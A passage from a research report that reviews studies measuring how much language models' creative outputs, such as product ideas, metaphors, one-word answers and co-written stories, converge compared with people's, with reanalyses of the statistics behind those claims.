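The difference was larger among the best ideas. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 top-rated ideas and students produced five, so a GPT-4 idea was seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. That ratio is uncertain because it depends on only five student ideas, and a rough 95% interval runs from about 3 to 23. A modest shift in the average can also produce a large ratio at the top. The reported percentiles imply that the students' ideas had a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. If GPT-4's ideas had the same bell-curve distribution but averaged 7.5 points higher, which was its average advantage across both pools, they would take about 31 of the top 40 places.

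GPT-4's writing style alone does not appear to explain the gap in purchase intent between its ideas and the students'. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style without adding details, and a new group of 203 people rated both versions. Rewriting raised purchase intent by only 0.9 points (interval −0.5 to 2.3), and even the upper end is too small to explain the gap. The students were MBA students, who may pitch unusually well, so the result may not apply to other people.

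The original student ideas averaged 55.6% in this second survey, compared with 40.4% in the first. The raters were different people, and the students' ideas were no longer rated alongside GPT-4's. Either change might explain the increase, which suggests that the percentages are useful for comparing ideas within one survey but not for predicting sales.

A third group rated how novel each idea seemed compared with other products they had seen. The students' ideas averaged 40.6%, and GPT-4's averaged 36.7% without examples and 36.1% with them. The differences are statistically significant but small, so GPT-4 probably wasn't just listing products already on sale.

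### Searching for the best idea

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, treat brainstorming as a search in which only the best ideas count. They argue that most organisations would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 good ones. In their theory, the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas a group generates, the average and variance of their quality, and how well the group can tell good ideas from bad.

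Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and someone always recognises the best idea. The expected quality of the best of n independent ideas is then:

E[best of n] = μ + σ mₙ

Here mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table applies the formula to three invented sources.

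| Number of ideas | People (mean 40, SD 12) | Model with less variance (mean 48, SD 8) | Model with equal variance (mean 48, SD 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 10 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| 100 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 78.1 |
| 1,000 | 78.9 | 73.9 | 86.9 |

The model with less variance has an average 8 points higher than people's and a standard deviation 4 points lower. Its best idea is better than people's best when 8 > 4mₙ, which holds up to about 27 ideas. Beyond that, people's best idea is better. The model with equal variance has a better best idea than people at every number of ideas.

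The product study resembles the last column, because the standard deviations of purchase intent were similar in all three pools. GPT-4 was therefore the better source for a company that wants one popular product and can test every candidate. This conclusion is less certain for very rare ideas, because if one human idea in several thousand is a breakthrough, a sample of 200 will probably miss it, and the sample's standard deviation won't reveal it.

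### Better ideas in a less diverse set

Terwiesch and colleagues measured how varied each set of ideas was by the average similarity between pairs of ideas, computed from their embeddings. A book holder and a laptop riser, for example, count as similar because both are adjustable stands that make reading more comfortable, while a water-bottle strap is far from both. The average similarity was 0.221 for the students' ideas and 0.414 for GPT-4's. It rose to 0.428 when GPT-4 was shown examples of good human ideas, so the examples made its ideas slightly less varied.

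Some of this difference comes from style. The students used questions, exclamations and personal anecdotes, while GPT-4 wrote uniform product descriptions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 ideas in one neutral style and measured them again. The difference shrank from 0.193 to 0.154 for the ideas without examples and from 0.207 to 0.186 for those with examples, so 80% to 90% of it remained.

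A less diverse set of ideas can still contain more of the best ones, because the search formula depends on variance in quality, while diversity here measures how much the ideas differ in meaning. Ten desk organisers, for example, can range from useless to excellent. GPT-4's ideas were more similar in meaning than the students' but varied about as much in quality.

Similarity hurts the search when two ideas are so close that they count as the same product, because the second adds nothing. But the expected quality of the best idea rises slowly with the number of distinct ideas, so the first duplicates lower it only slightly. If half of 100 ideas repeated others, the expected best would fall from 2.51 to 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 11.5 points, that is a loss of 3 points, less than half of GPT-4's average advantage. By the same calculation, the expected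 best of 100 GPT-4 ideas would match that of 100 distinct student ideas even if only about 20 of the GPT-4 ideas were distinct.

A diverse set of ideas has other benefits that this calculation leaves out. Purchase intent is only an early guess at an idea's value, so innovation managers usually fund several ideas rather than one. If most of those ideas are study aids and desk accessories, one mistaken assumption about what students want can make many of them fail together. A survey at one point in time cannot reveal that shared risk. Low diversity also does more harm when many companies consult the same model, since each may get a good idea that its competitors also have.

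### Whether the extra human variety consists of poor ideas

People may produce a more varied set of ideas partly because they have more bad ones, and there is some evidence for this. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the cosine distance from each student idea to the closest GPT-4 idea. An idea that was 0.1 farther away had purchase intent about 2.9 points lower on average. Distance was not significantly related to rated novelty.

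They also divided all 400 ideas at the median for purchase intent and at the median for novelty:

| | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| High purchase intent, high novelty | 48 | 48 |
| High purchase intent, low novelty | 30 | 74 |
| Low purchase intent, high novelty | 69 | 34 |
| Low purchase intent, low novelty | 53 | 44 |

The last row is 200 minus the other three rows. Students wrote twice as many ideas that were novel but unappealing, and GPT-4 wrote far more that were appealing but familiar. The two pools had the same number of ideas that were both appealing and novel.

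The students' better-rated ideas tended to be closer to GPT-4's, but distance from the nearest GPT-4 idea explained only 8% of the variation in the students' purchase intent. If both quantities follow bell curves, the better-rated half of the students' ideas was closer by slightly less than half a standard deviation on average, so many good ideas must also have been some distance from anything the model wrote. GPT-4's ideas had higher purchase intent than the students' among the best ideas as well as the worst, by 10.6 points at the 5th percentile, 5.8 at the median and 8.0 at the 90th.

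A more direct test would compare the diversity of only the well-rated ideas from each source, but Terwiesch and colleagues report diversity for the full pools. The 78 student ideas with high purchase intent could have been as similar to each other as GPT-4's were, if the other student ideas were diverse enough to bring the average similarity down to 0.221. The weak link between distance and quality makes this unlikely, but doesn't rule it out.

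Whether an idea counts as poor also depends on the buyer. The raters judged whether they would buy a product themselves, so one that only a few people badly need could get a low average rating even if all of those people wanted it.

### The same comparison in earlier studies

Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three earlier studies to see whether the loss of diversity was specific to products for college students. Boussioux and colleagues (2024) had collected business ideas for a circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of discarding them. Their data formed two datasets, one of unmet needs and one of solutions, each with 54 human ideas and 30 GPT-4 ideas from each of six prompting conditions. Hubert and colleagues (2024) had asked 151 American adults to imagine the consequences of unlikely events, and compared their 1,781 ideas with 1,710 from GPT-4. Stevenson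 and colleagues (2022) had asked 42 Dutch students to think of unusual uses for objects, and compared their 774 ideas with 781 from the older GPT-3.

The table gives mean pairwise similarity and Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups divided by their standard deviation.

| Task | People | Model | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| College products | 0.221 | 0.414 to 0.428 | 4.2 to 4.4 |
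| Circular economy, needs | 0.254 | 0.448 to 0.642 | 2.6 to 5.2 |
| Circular economy, solutions | 0.382 | 0.559 to 0.678 | 3.2 to 5.5 |
| Consequences of unlikely events | 0.112 | 0.270 | 3.9 |
| Unusual uses for objects | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.4 |

The model's ideas were significantly more alike than the human ideas in all 16 comparisons. They were also more alike in all 32 comparisons using two other measures, one based on similarity to the centre of the set and the other on the shortest network of links connecting all the ideas. The comparisons are not independent, because 12 of the 16 reuse the human ideas from one study.

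The d values of 4 or 5, far above the 0.8 conventionally considered large, are partly a product of the method. Each idea's score is its average similarity to every other idea in the pool. Averaging over dozens or hundreds of pairs leaves little variation between scores, and d is the difference in means divided by that variation. For the college products without examples, d drops from 4.2 to 2.0 when the same ideas are scored by similarity to the centre. The similarities themselves better show how much the sets differ, but they are comparable only within a row because baseline similarity differs between tasks.

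Terwiesch and colleagues also combined the five datasets in a single statistical model, which estimated the average increase in similarity at 0.090, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.142. That estimate is difficult to reconcile with the separate results because the model's human baseline, 0.063, is below the human average in every dataset. The results agree in direction across four different tasks, which is stronger evidence than the pooled estimate.

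The gap is much smaller for unusual uses, perhaps because GPT-3 was less repetitive than its successor, or because short answers about a brick or a fork leave less room for people and models to differ. GPT-3 appears in only one dataset, so these data can't distinguish between the two explanations. All the models in this reanalysis are now old. Terwiesch and colleagues also tested later models, and most gave more varied product ideas than GPT-4, but none matched the students' variety.

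### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists use short tests to measure divergent thinking, which is the ability to come up with many different ideas. In one test, people think of unusual uses for an object. In another, the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and their score is based on the average distance in meaning between the words.

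That score measures variety within one answer. A model that named the same ten unrelated words on every run would score well each time, but its set diversity would be zero. The unusual-uses test has a similar limit when researchers score answers only for originality. A use for a brick can be rare among people even if a model suggests it in every session.

Shen and Uzzi (2026) used the ten-word test in *Human versus Machine Creativity*, a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The study included 9,198 people and 215,542 observations from models, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *揭示人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的本质差异与协作潜力* (2025). Both groups averaged about 79 out of 100, but human scores ranged from about 35 to 95 and model scores from 70 to 85, according to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026). The researchers also drew 1,000 words at random from each group's answers and found 577 different words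 in the human sample and 181 in the model sample.

Only the word count is direct evidence of how varied the lists are as a group, since lists can get similar scores without sharing a word. The low human scores probably include people who misunderstood the task or rushed through it, so their lists would be no loss. Losing the high-scoring lists would matter, because the best people consistently outscored even the most advanced models, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Haipeng Shen told HKU Bulletin that equal averages made sense because the models learn from human data, but by that reasoning the range of scores should match too.

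Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) seem at first to contradict this in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, reporting that a single model's results vary widely between sessions. They gave 14 models the ten-word test 100 times each, in a new session each time, and ranked each score against those of 8,907 people. The models averaged the 60th percentile, but individual runs ranged from below the 1st to above the 99th. Even GPT-4.5, which did better than most, fell below the human median in six of its 100 runs.

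The two studies' results agree once the percentiles are converted back into scores. GPT-4o averaged 77.3 with a standard deviation of 2.9, so about 95% of its runs should fall between 71.6 and 83.1, which is almost the range HKU Bulletin gives for models. Many people score in this range, so a difference of a few points moves a model past a large share of them. Haase and colleagues measured how much the scores varied, not whether the same words recurred, so their result is compatible with heavy repetition.

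The researchers also had the models list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe, an umbrella and a paper clip. An automated scorer rated originality, and the results were ranked against those of 151 people. Every model beat the average person, with mean percentiles between 66 and 78, but only 3 of 1,061 model responses (0.28%) reached the human top 10%.

In the product study, by contrast, GPT-4 took most of the places in the top 10%. That study measured quality by purchase intent, which is higher for products that many people want, whereas originality scores are higher for answers that few people would give. A model that favours familiar but well-made ideas would do well on purchase intent but rarely reach the top for originality. The ratings of the college products fit this, since GPT-4's largest group of ideas was appealing but less novel.

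Other work on the ten-word test also finds that models such as GPT-4 score above the average person but well below highly creative people. A 2024 study led by Bellemare-Pepin, *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared models with people, and the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* reports this result.

heise online's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group* describes a comparison of 22 models with more than 100 people on unusual uses, the ten-word test and a chain of 20 word associations. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*, which appears to cover the same study, reports that a single model answer could look highly creative even though the models' answers were significantly more alike than people's.

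## Whether different models give the same answers

Switching models or pooling answers from several adds little variety if the models all favour the same answers. The comparison of Reddit stories suggests that they might, since annotators usually found stories by two different models more similar to each other than to a person's story. Other studies test this with many more models and with shorter answers, which are easier to compare.

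### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, assembled Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,000 real requests to language models, each with many acceptable answers. They sorted the requests into six broad types, such as brainstorming, and 17 narrower ones. Examples include writing a blurb about a religion called The Next Exodus Society and explaining what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. They reported that a model tends to repeat itself when it answers the same request several times. They found the similarity between different models even more striking, and called the pattern the Artificial Hivemind.

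Their most prominent example is the request "Write a metaphor involving time". They gave it to 25 models, 50 times each, and plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions. They saw just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

For other requests, the evidence is mainly cosine similarity between answers, with 0.7 and 0.8 as thresholds for convergence. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For comparison, answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. To look for overlap between models, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to a request and found that they came from about eight models.

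*IDEAFix* (2026), which tests ways of prompting models for more creative ideas, found a similar overlap between models from different companies. The models' ideas leaned heavily towards digital and technological solutions, so all the models may neglect low-tech ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the Hivemind evidence in September 2026, using new answers and some of the original ones. Their criticisms concern the first version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, who posted a second version on October 6, 2026.

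### One dominant metaphor instead of two clusters

Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers by asking 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for metaphors about time and eleven other topics, 50 times each. They also obtained 2,150 of the original study's answers to the time prompt, from 43 models with open weights. These are a different set from the 1,250 answers in the plot, so the reanalysis tests the two-cluster claim on closely related data.

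A two-dimensional plot of embeddings leaves out information from their other dimensions. In the new data, the two plotted dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, so Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering algorithms on the full embeddings. On the original answers, one algorithm found more than 40 clusters, another five and the third four. All three found more than two, but their counts differ so widely that counting clusters is clearly a poor way to count ideas.

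Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. The weaver, supposedly the second cluster, appeared in only 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the original ones, and it wasn't the second most common image in either set. The other answers compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier, a candle and many rarer things. Recognising a river takes little judgment, so the river's share probably doesn't depend much on which model did the labelling.

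The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, and the answers appear more uniform than it suggests. If half of them used a river and half a weaver, two random answers would match half the time. But among the 617 new answers with only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, so two random answers from this group would match at least 72% of the time (0.851²).

Schaeffer and colleagues stress the many rare images because a different prompt might elicit them without retraining. However, most of these images come from answers that listed several metaphors, and five of the fifteen models wrote most of those lists. Of the 37 images in the new data, 26 never appeared in an answer that gave only one metaphor. A model that lists a calligrapher among several suggestions might almost never choose it when it has to pick one.

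Time is also an extreme topic, with the most similar answers within each model of all twelve topics and, by Claude's labels, the second most concentrated ideas. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea for a topic accounted for about 48% of the answers Claude could classify, and the effective number of ideas was about 3.3. This is a narrow range for 750 answers per topic from fifteen models, but the ideas are much less concentrated than the time example suggests.

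### How much similarity comes from the prompt

The comparison value of about 0.1, which makes thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 look demanding, comes from answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used the similarity floor, which they measured on pairs of original answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. Pairs identified by a clustering algorithm across 50 requests had a median similarity of 0.72, and pairs identified from Claude's labels for 15 requests had a median of 0.70.

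| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the original study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, identified by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, identified by Claude | 54% | 20% |

The first row comes from a test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. The original study's figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high.

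More than half of the pairs with different ideas pass the 0.7 threshold, so passing it is weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Passing the 0.8 threshold is stronger evidence, because the original pairs pass it about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many pairs share an idea. Suppose that a share d of the pairs with different ideas passes 0.8, and that every pair with the same idea does. The share f of pairs with the same idea then follows from the 61.2% of all pairs that pass:

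f + (1 − f) × d = 0.612

The value of f is 43% when d is 0.32 and 52% when d is 0.20. If some pairs with the same idea fall below 0.8, f must be higher. So about half of the pairs or more would share an idea, if the rates for 15 or 50 requests hold across the original study.

Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so their study doesn't show whether different models give the same idea more often than different people would. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might favour that comparison too.

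The count of eight models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the models had nothing in common, the 50 most similar answers would all come from whichever model repeated itself most. If the models were indistinguishable, about 22 of the 25 would appear, because each would have only about a 13% chance of being absent from the 50 answers (0.96⁵⁰). Eight lies between these extremes, but nobody has measured the count for 25 sources that differ as much as people do.

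### Seven models compared with 102 people

In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) compared models with people on shorter tasks by giving both the same creativity tests. This appears to be the comparison of 22 models that heise online described. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Emily Wenger said people might wonder whether different models would take them in different directions, and that, based on her results, the answer is basically no.

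The preprint *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) describes three tests. Participants listed unusual uses for five objects, named ten unrelated words, and took a test called Forward Flow, in which they started from a word such as "candle" and kept writing the next word that came to mind, up to 20 words. The main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer, because models from the same developer may share training data and methods. The seven included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B. Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 people online and removed 12 as suspected bots.

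They measured originality for each participant, and the mean cosine distance between the answers of different participants.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

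Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but their answers were much more alike on all three tests.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the Hivemind evidence. People and models answered the same prompts, so the prompt makes answers more similar in both groups. The distances are also only between answers from different people or different models, so a model that repeats itself does not lower the distances.

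Differences in format could still explain part of the gap. The models at first described their uses at greater length than people did, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the lengths were similar. They then repeated the comparison using only single-word uses. The distance was 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people, a gap about half the size of the original. Phrasing may therefore account for up to half of the difference on this test. The single-word lists may also contain different numbers of uses, and longer lists tend to look more alike because their embeddings average over more items.

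Because the online participants might have used chatbots, Wenger and Kenett also compared the participants' answers with those other researchers had collected from people in person before chatbots became common. The older answers were slightly more varied on the unusual-uses test and slightly less varied on the other two, so there is no consistent sign that chatbot use affected the online answers.

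Wenger and Kenett tested whether related models are especially similar by comparing five of Meta's Llama models on unusual uses for ten objects. The average distance between the Llama models was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between models from different developers. This suggests that switching to another company's model adds hardly any more variety than switching to another model from the same company. But five models form only ten pairs, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

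The study provides good evidence that models resemble each other more than people do on short creativity tests. It only partly makes up for the missing human baseline in the Hivemind study, because listing uses for a fork is very different from writing a blurb or a metaphor. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The extremely small p-values, one of them about 10⁻⁸⁰, overstate the certainty because every participant appears in many pairs.

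### One-word answers from 105 models

When every answer is a single word, researchers can count exact matches without using embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and in a separate prompt to pick a word. Each model answered all 96 prompts eight times.

The models named an oak in 95% of their answers about trees and a hammer in 95% of those about tools. For 28 of the 96 prompts, at least 80% of the answers were the same, and the median share of the most common answer was 58%. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Answers other than the most common one were often the same too. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

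Several simple explanations don't fully account for this agreement. Weak models don't cause it, because the 87 models from major labs agreed slightly more than the full set did. The one-word limit doesn't cause it either, since "oak" was just as dominant when Parikh let the models answer freely. Word frequency in ordinary text also doesn't fully explain it. A program that picked among the same answers in proportion to their frequency would give the models' favourite 12% of the time on average, while Parikh observed 63%.

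For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed members of the same categories around 2004, counting only each student's first answer. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers, while 31% of the students named it first. At these rates, three random model answers would all be "oak" 86% of the time (0.95³), compared with 3% for three random students (0.31³).

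These shares reflect both how often each model repeats itself and how often different models give the same answer. To separate the two, Parikh counted each model once per category, using its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. Using each model's most frequent answer instead of a random one somewhat understates the models' variety, but this probably explains only part of such a large gap.

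The one-vote comparison also provides some evidence about how well the models cover the range of human answers. Of the models' votes, 92% were for an answer that at least one student had also given, but the models left out many of the students' answers, including some common ones. For example, 14% of the students named orange as their first fruit, but the models gave it in only 3 of 828 answers, a rate almost 40 times lower. A researcher who used these models to imitate the students would therefore hardly ever see orange.

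The students' answers were not always more varied than the models'. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers. Students from many countries would presumably have given more varied answers.

The two procedures also differed, because the students knew they would list several members of each category and the models gave only one. Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. Diamond made up 30% of the models' answers when the prompt asked for a gemstone, but 88% when it asked for a precious stone. The census prompts don't ask for unusual answers, so the census measures agreement on typical examples, such as an oak for a tree. That agreement may not carry over to tasks that call for originality. In a side test, however, Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, and durian made up 44% of the answers.

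Parikh also scored each model by how surprising its answers were compared with those of all the other models. The score of an answer a, in bits, is:

s(a) = −log₂((c + 1) / (N + V))

Here c is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers in the category. An answer that makes up 95% of the others' answers scores about 0.1, and one that makes up 1% scores about 6.5. Adding 1 to c keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave.

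The average score ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, so the choice of model makes some difference. Most of the leading companies' assistants scored between 1 and 2. Models from the same family also shared some of their rarer answers. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match came from the same family, while about 43 would be expected from how often each model gave common and rare answers. The census may have detected a family resemblance too weak to establish in the comparison of five Llama models.

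### Whether newer models are more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed unusual uses for ten objects and answered 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, once each. The researchers divided the releases into nine periods and, within each period, measured the cosine distance between answers to the same prompt from different providers' models.

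The average distance for unusual uses fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For the more realistic Infinity-Chat requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The fitted trends decline by about 22% for unusual uses and 4% for the Infinity-Chat requests.

Some providers had released many more models than others. To give providers equal weight, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and distance declined every time. The decline could still have several causes. If new providers trained their models on the outputs of established ones, for example, the average distance would fall even if the established providers' models hadn't changed. Newer models may also write longer lists of uses, which could affect distance because the researchers embedded each list as a single text. They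 leave checks of response length for future work.

The study has no human comparison, but Wenger and Kenett used the same embedding model and the same kind of test and measured a distance of 0.738 between people. Even the earliest models were only about 0.50 apart, so they seem to have been much more alike than people are. The comparison is rough because the objects and procedures differed.

Most of the later models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested gave more varied product ideas than GPT-4 did. This result and the seemingly opposite trend in Patel and colleagues' results can both be true, because the former measured variety within each model and the latter measured distance between models. For example, one early model might always suggest a desk lamp and another always suggest a water bottle. Their answers would always differ, even though neither model has any variety. If their successors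 both choose at random from the same ten products, each gives much more varied answers, but the two agree 10% of the time. Someone who uses only one model is better off with the successor, but someone who uses both successors gets no products from the second that the first couldn't also suggest.

It isn't clear that individual models' answers have become more varied in general. Schaeffer and colleagues tested fifteen models, many of them from 2025 and 2026, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between metaphors that the same model wrote on the same topic. This is close to what Jiang and colleagues reported for older models, although the prompts differed. GPT-4 was unusually repetitive compared with people, so later models could be more varied than GPT-4 without variety increasing steadily from one release to the next.

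Parikh followed each company's releases separately so that new providers entering the market couldn't create a trend. Across six major providers, later models gave less surprising answers, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between release order and score. But some of the newer models were small, fast versions, and small and large models may differ for reasons unrelated to release date. When Parikh compared models only with others in the same size class, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

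Models in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen series became more conventional over time, while DeepSeek's went back and forth. Claude models became more conventional up to Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score of all, but Opus 5 scored 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Opus 5.5 then fell back to 1.35. The ranking hardly changed when Parikh gave older and newer releases equal weight, which suggests that older models don't seem unusual only because most of the models in the comparison are recent.

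Part of any trend may come from how companies set up their models. Many newer models reason before they answer, and Parikh could switch this off for 25 models. Their average score was 1.54 with the standard settings and 2.10 without reasoning, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers with the standard settings. A company could therefore make its model's answers more like other models' by turning reasoning on by default, without retraining the model.

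## What happens when many people write with a model

So far this report has compared people's work with text that a model wrote alone. Most users instead ask a model for an idea, use or ignore it, and write or edit the rest themselves. Their finished texts can become more alike in content (what a text says, such as the events of a story), structure (how it arranges that content) or style (its wording). These don't always change together. In the metaphor experiment, for instance, when people let GPT-4o write only the explanations, the explanations became more alike but the images stayed varied.

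### How shared suggestions bring texts together

Suppose that everyone in a group ends up with either an idea of their own or one suggested by the model, and that a share a of them takes the suggestion. The chance that two random people have the same idea is then:

M = (1−a)² m_h + 2a(1−a) m_x + a² m_m

Here m_h is the chance that two people working alone have the same idea, m_m is the chance that two suggestions match, and m_x is the chance that one person's own idea matches another's suggestion.

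As in the example of a contaminated human baseline, Pool A can stand for people's ideas and Pool B for the model's, where B's common idea is one of A's ten and its rare ideas are not. Then m_h is 10%, m_m is 64% and m_x is 8%.

| Share of people who take the suggestion | Chance that two people have the same idea |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 64% |

When a fifth of people take a model's suggestion, the group's diversity barely changes, because two people's texts usually converge only if both people took one. Texts by people who use a model should therefore lose less diversity than texts by the model alone.

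Under the same formula, using a model can also make matches less likely. If suggestions were as varied as people's ideas and came from the same range, all three chances would be 10% and using the model would make no difference. If the suggestions were equally varied but included only ideas that no person would have had, m_x would be zero, and the chance of a match would fall to 5% when half the group used them. So consulting a model narrows a group's ideas only if its suggestions are repetitive enough.

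A writer who can judge which of two ideas is better benefits from seeing a model's suggestion, but doesn't know that other people received a similar one. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off but the group produces a narrower range of work.

### Stories written from GPT-4's ideas

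Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned 95 to write without AI, 100 to a group that could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 to a group that could request up to five. About 88% of those who could request ideas asked for at least one. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had been offered help.

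The raters scored novelty 5.4% higher when writers could get one idea and 8.1% higher when they could get five. Usefulness, which meant that a story suited its audience and could become a published book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Writers with low scores on the ten-word test of divergent thinking gained the most from the ideas, while high scorers, whose stories were rated well even without them, gained almost nothing.

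To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group and multiplied the cosine by 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points and access to five by 0.72. They also measured how close each story was to an idea from GPT-4. The published paper and its preprint, *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (2023), express these increases as percentages of three different quantities:

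| Reported percentage | What increased | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% (one idea), 8.9% (up to five) | Similarity to the other stories in the group, by 0.87 and 0.72 points | The 8.10 points between the lowest and highest such score among stories written without AI |
| 5.2% (one idea), 5.0% (up to five) | Similarity to GPT-4's idea, by 4.29 and 4.11 points | The average such score among stories written without AI, 82.85 |
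| 24.3% (one idea, preprint only) | Similarity to GPT-4's idea, by 4.29 points | The 17.67 points between the lowest and highest such score among stories written without AI |

The 10.7% therefore doesn't mean that the stories became 10.7% more similar. It also depends on two extreme stories out of 95, so adding or removing one eccentric writer could change the percentage without changing the effect. It is fair to call the convergence real but modest. The increase was less than one point on a scale of 100, but stories written without AI differed by only 8.10 points on that scale.

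Letting writers request up to five ideas did not clearly reduce the convergence. The two groups differed by 0.15 points, which is less than the second group's standard error of about 0.24, calculated from the reported p-value. Writers with the option requested only 2.55 ideas on average, and choosing among them would have added little variety if GPT-4's ideas resembled each other.

### Variety within one person's ideas and between people

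In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) measured both kinds of variety in one experiment. Their 36 participants did four idea-generation tasks based on the Torrance tests, a standard set of creativity tests. Each person did half with ChatGPT and half with a non-AI creativity tool, and together they produced 1,271 ideas.

Different people's ideas were more similar when they used ChatGPT than when they used the other tool, but each person's own ideas were about as varied with either. A user would therefore have seen a normal range of ideas in their own list and no sign that other people had similar ones. The sample is small, but everyone used both tools, which partly makes up for this by largely canceling out differences between people. The study doesn't show how ChatGPT users would have compared with people who had no help.

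In their reanalysis, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found lower diversity with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. The most extreme result came from the task that produced the nine toys called "Build-a-Breeze Castle", in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% of those from people who worked without it.

The share of unique ideas exaggerates repetition in large groups, because an idea counts as unique only if nobody else has a similar one. If 30 people drew at random from ten equally common ideas, only about 5% of their answers would be unique, even though the effective number of ideas would be 10. So the 6% could still reflect a fair amount of variety. The contrast with 100% is still striking because both groups did the same task.

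Padmakumar and He (2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback to follow instructions. According to Inoshita and colleagues' summary of the study, co-writing with InstructGPT made essays by different authors more similar and reduced the diversity of both wording and content. The base model caused no significant loss, although people took its suggestions too. The sentences people wrote themselves remained as varied as before, so the loss came mainly from InstructGPT's suggestions, which were more repetitive than the base model's.

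### Convergence of structure

Two essays can make different points and still develop them in the same order, with the same kinds of transitions. To test for this kind of convergence, Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of the 1,375 student essays described earlier using three different prompts. One prompt asked for an improved essay, another asked for stronger arguments, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs, and a third told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way.

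The variance of the cohesion ratings fell by 70% to 78%, which means their standard deviation fell from 0.47 for the students to about 0.22 to 0.26. However, the essays became more varied in how they handled different perspectives. Variety in the depth of their arguments fell with less specific prompts but rose with more specific ones.

Students took no part in the rewriting. If they could have rejected the model's changes, they would presumably have kept more of the original structure, so the result applies to cases where people accept the whole rewrite.

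### Convergence of style

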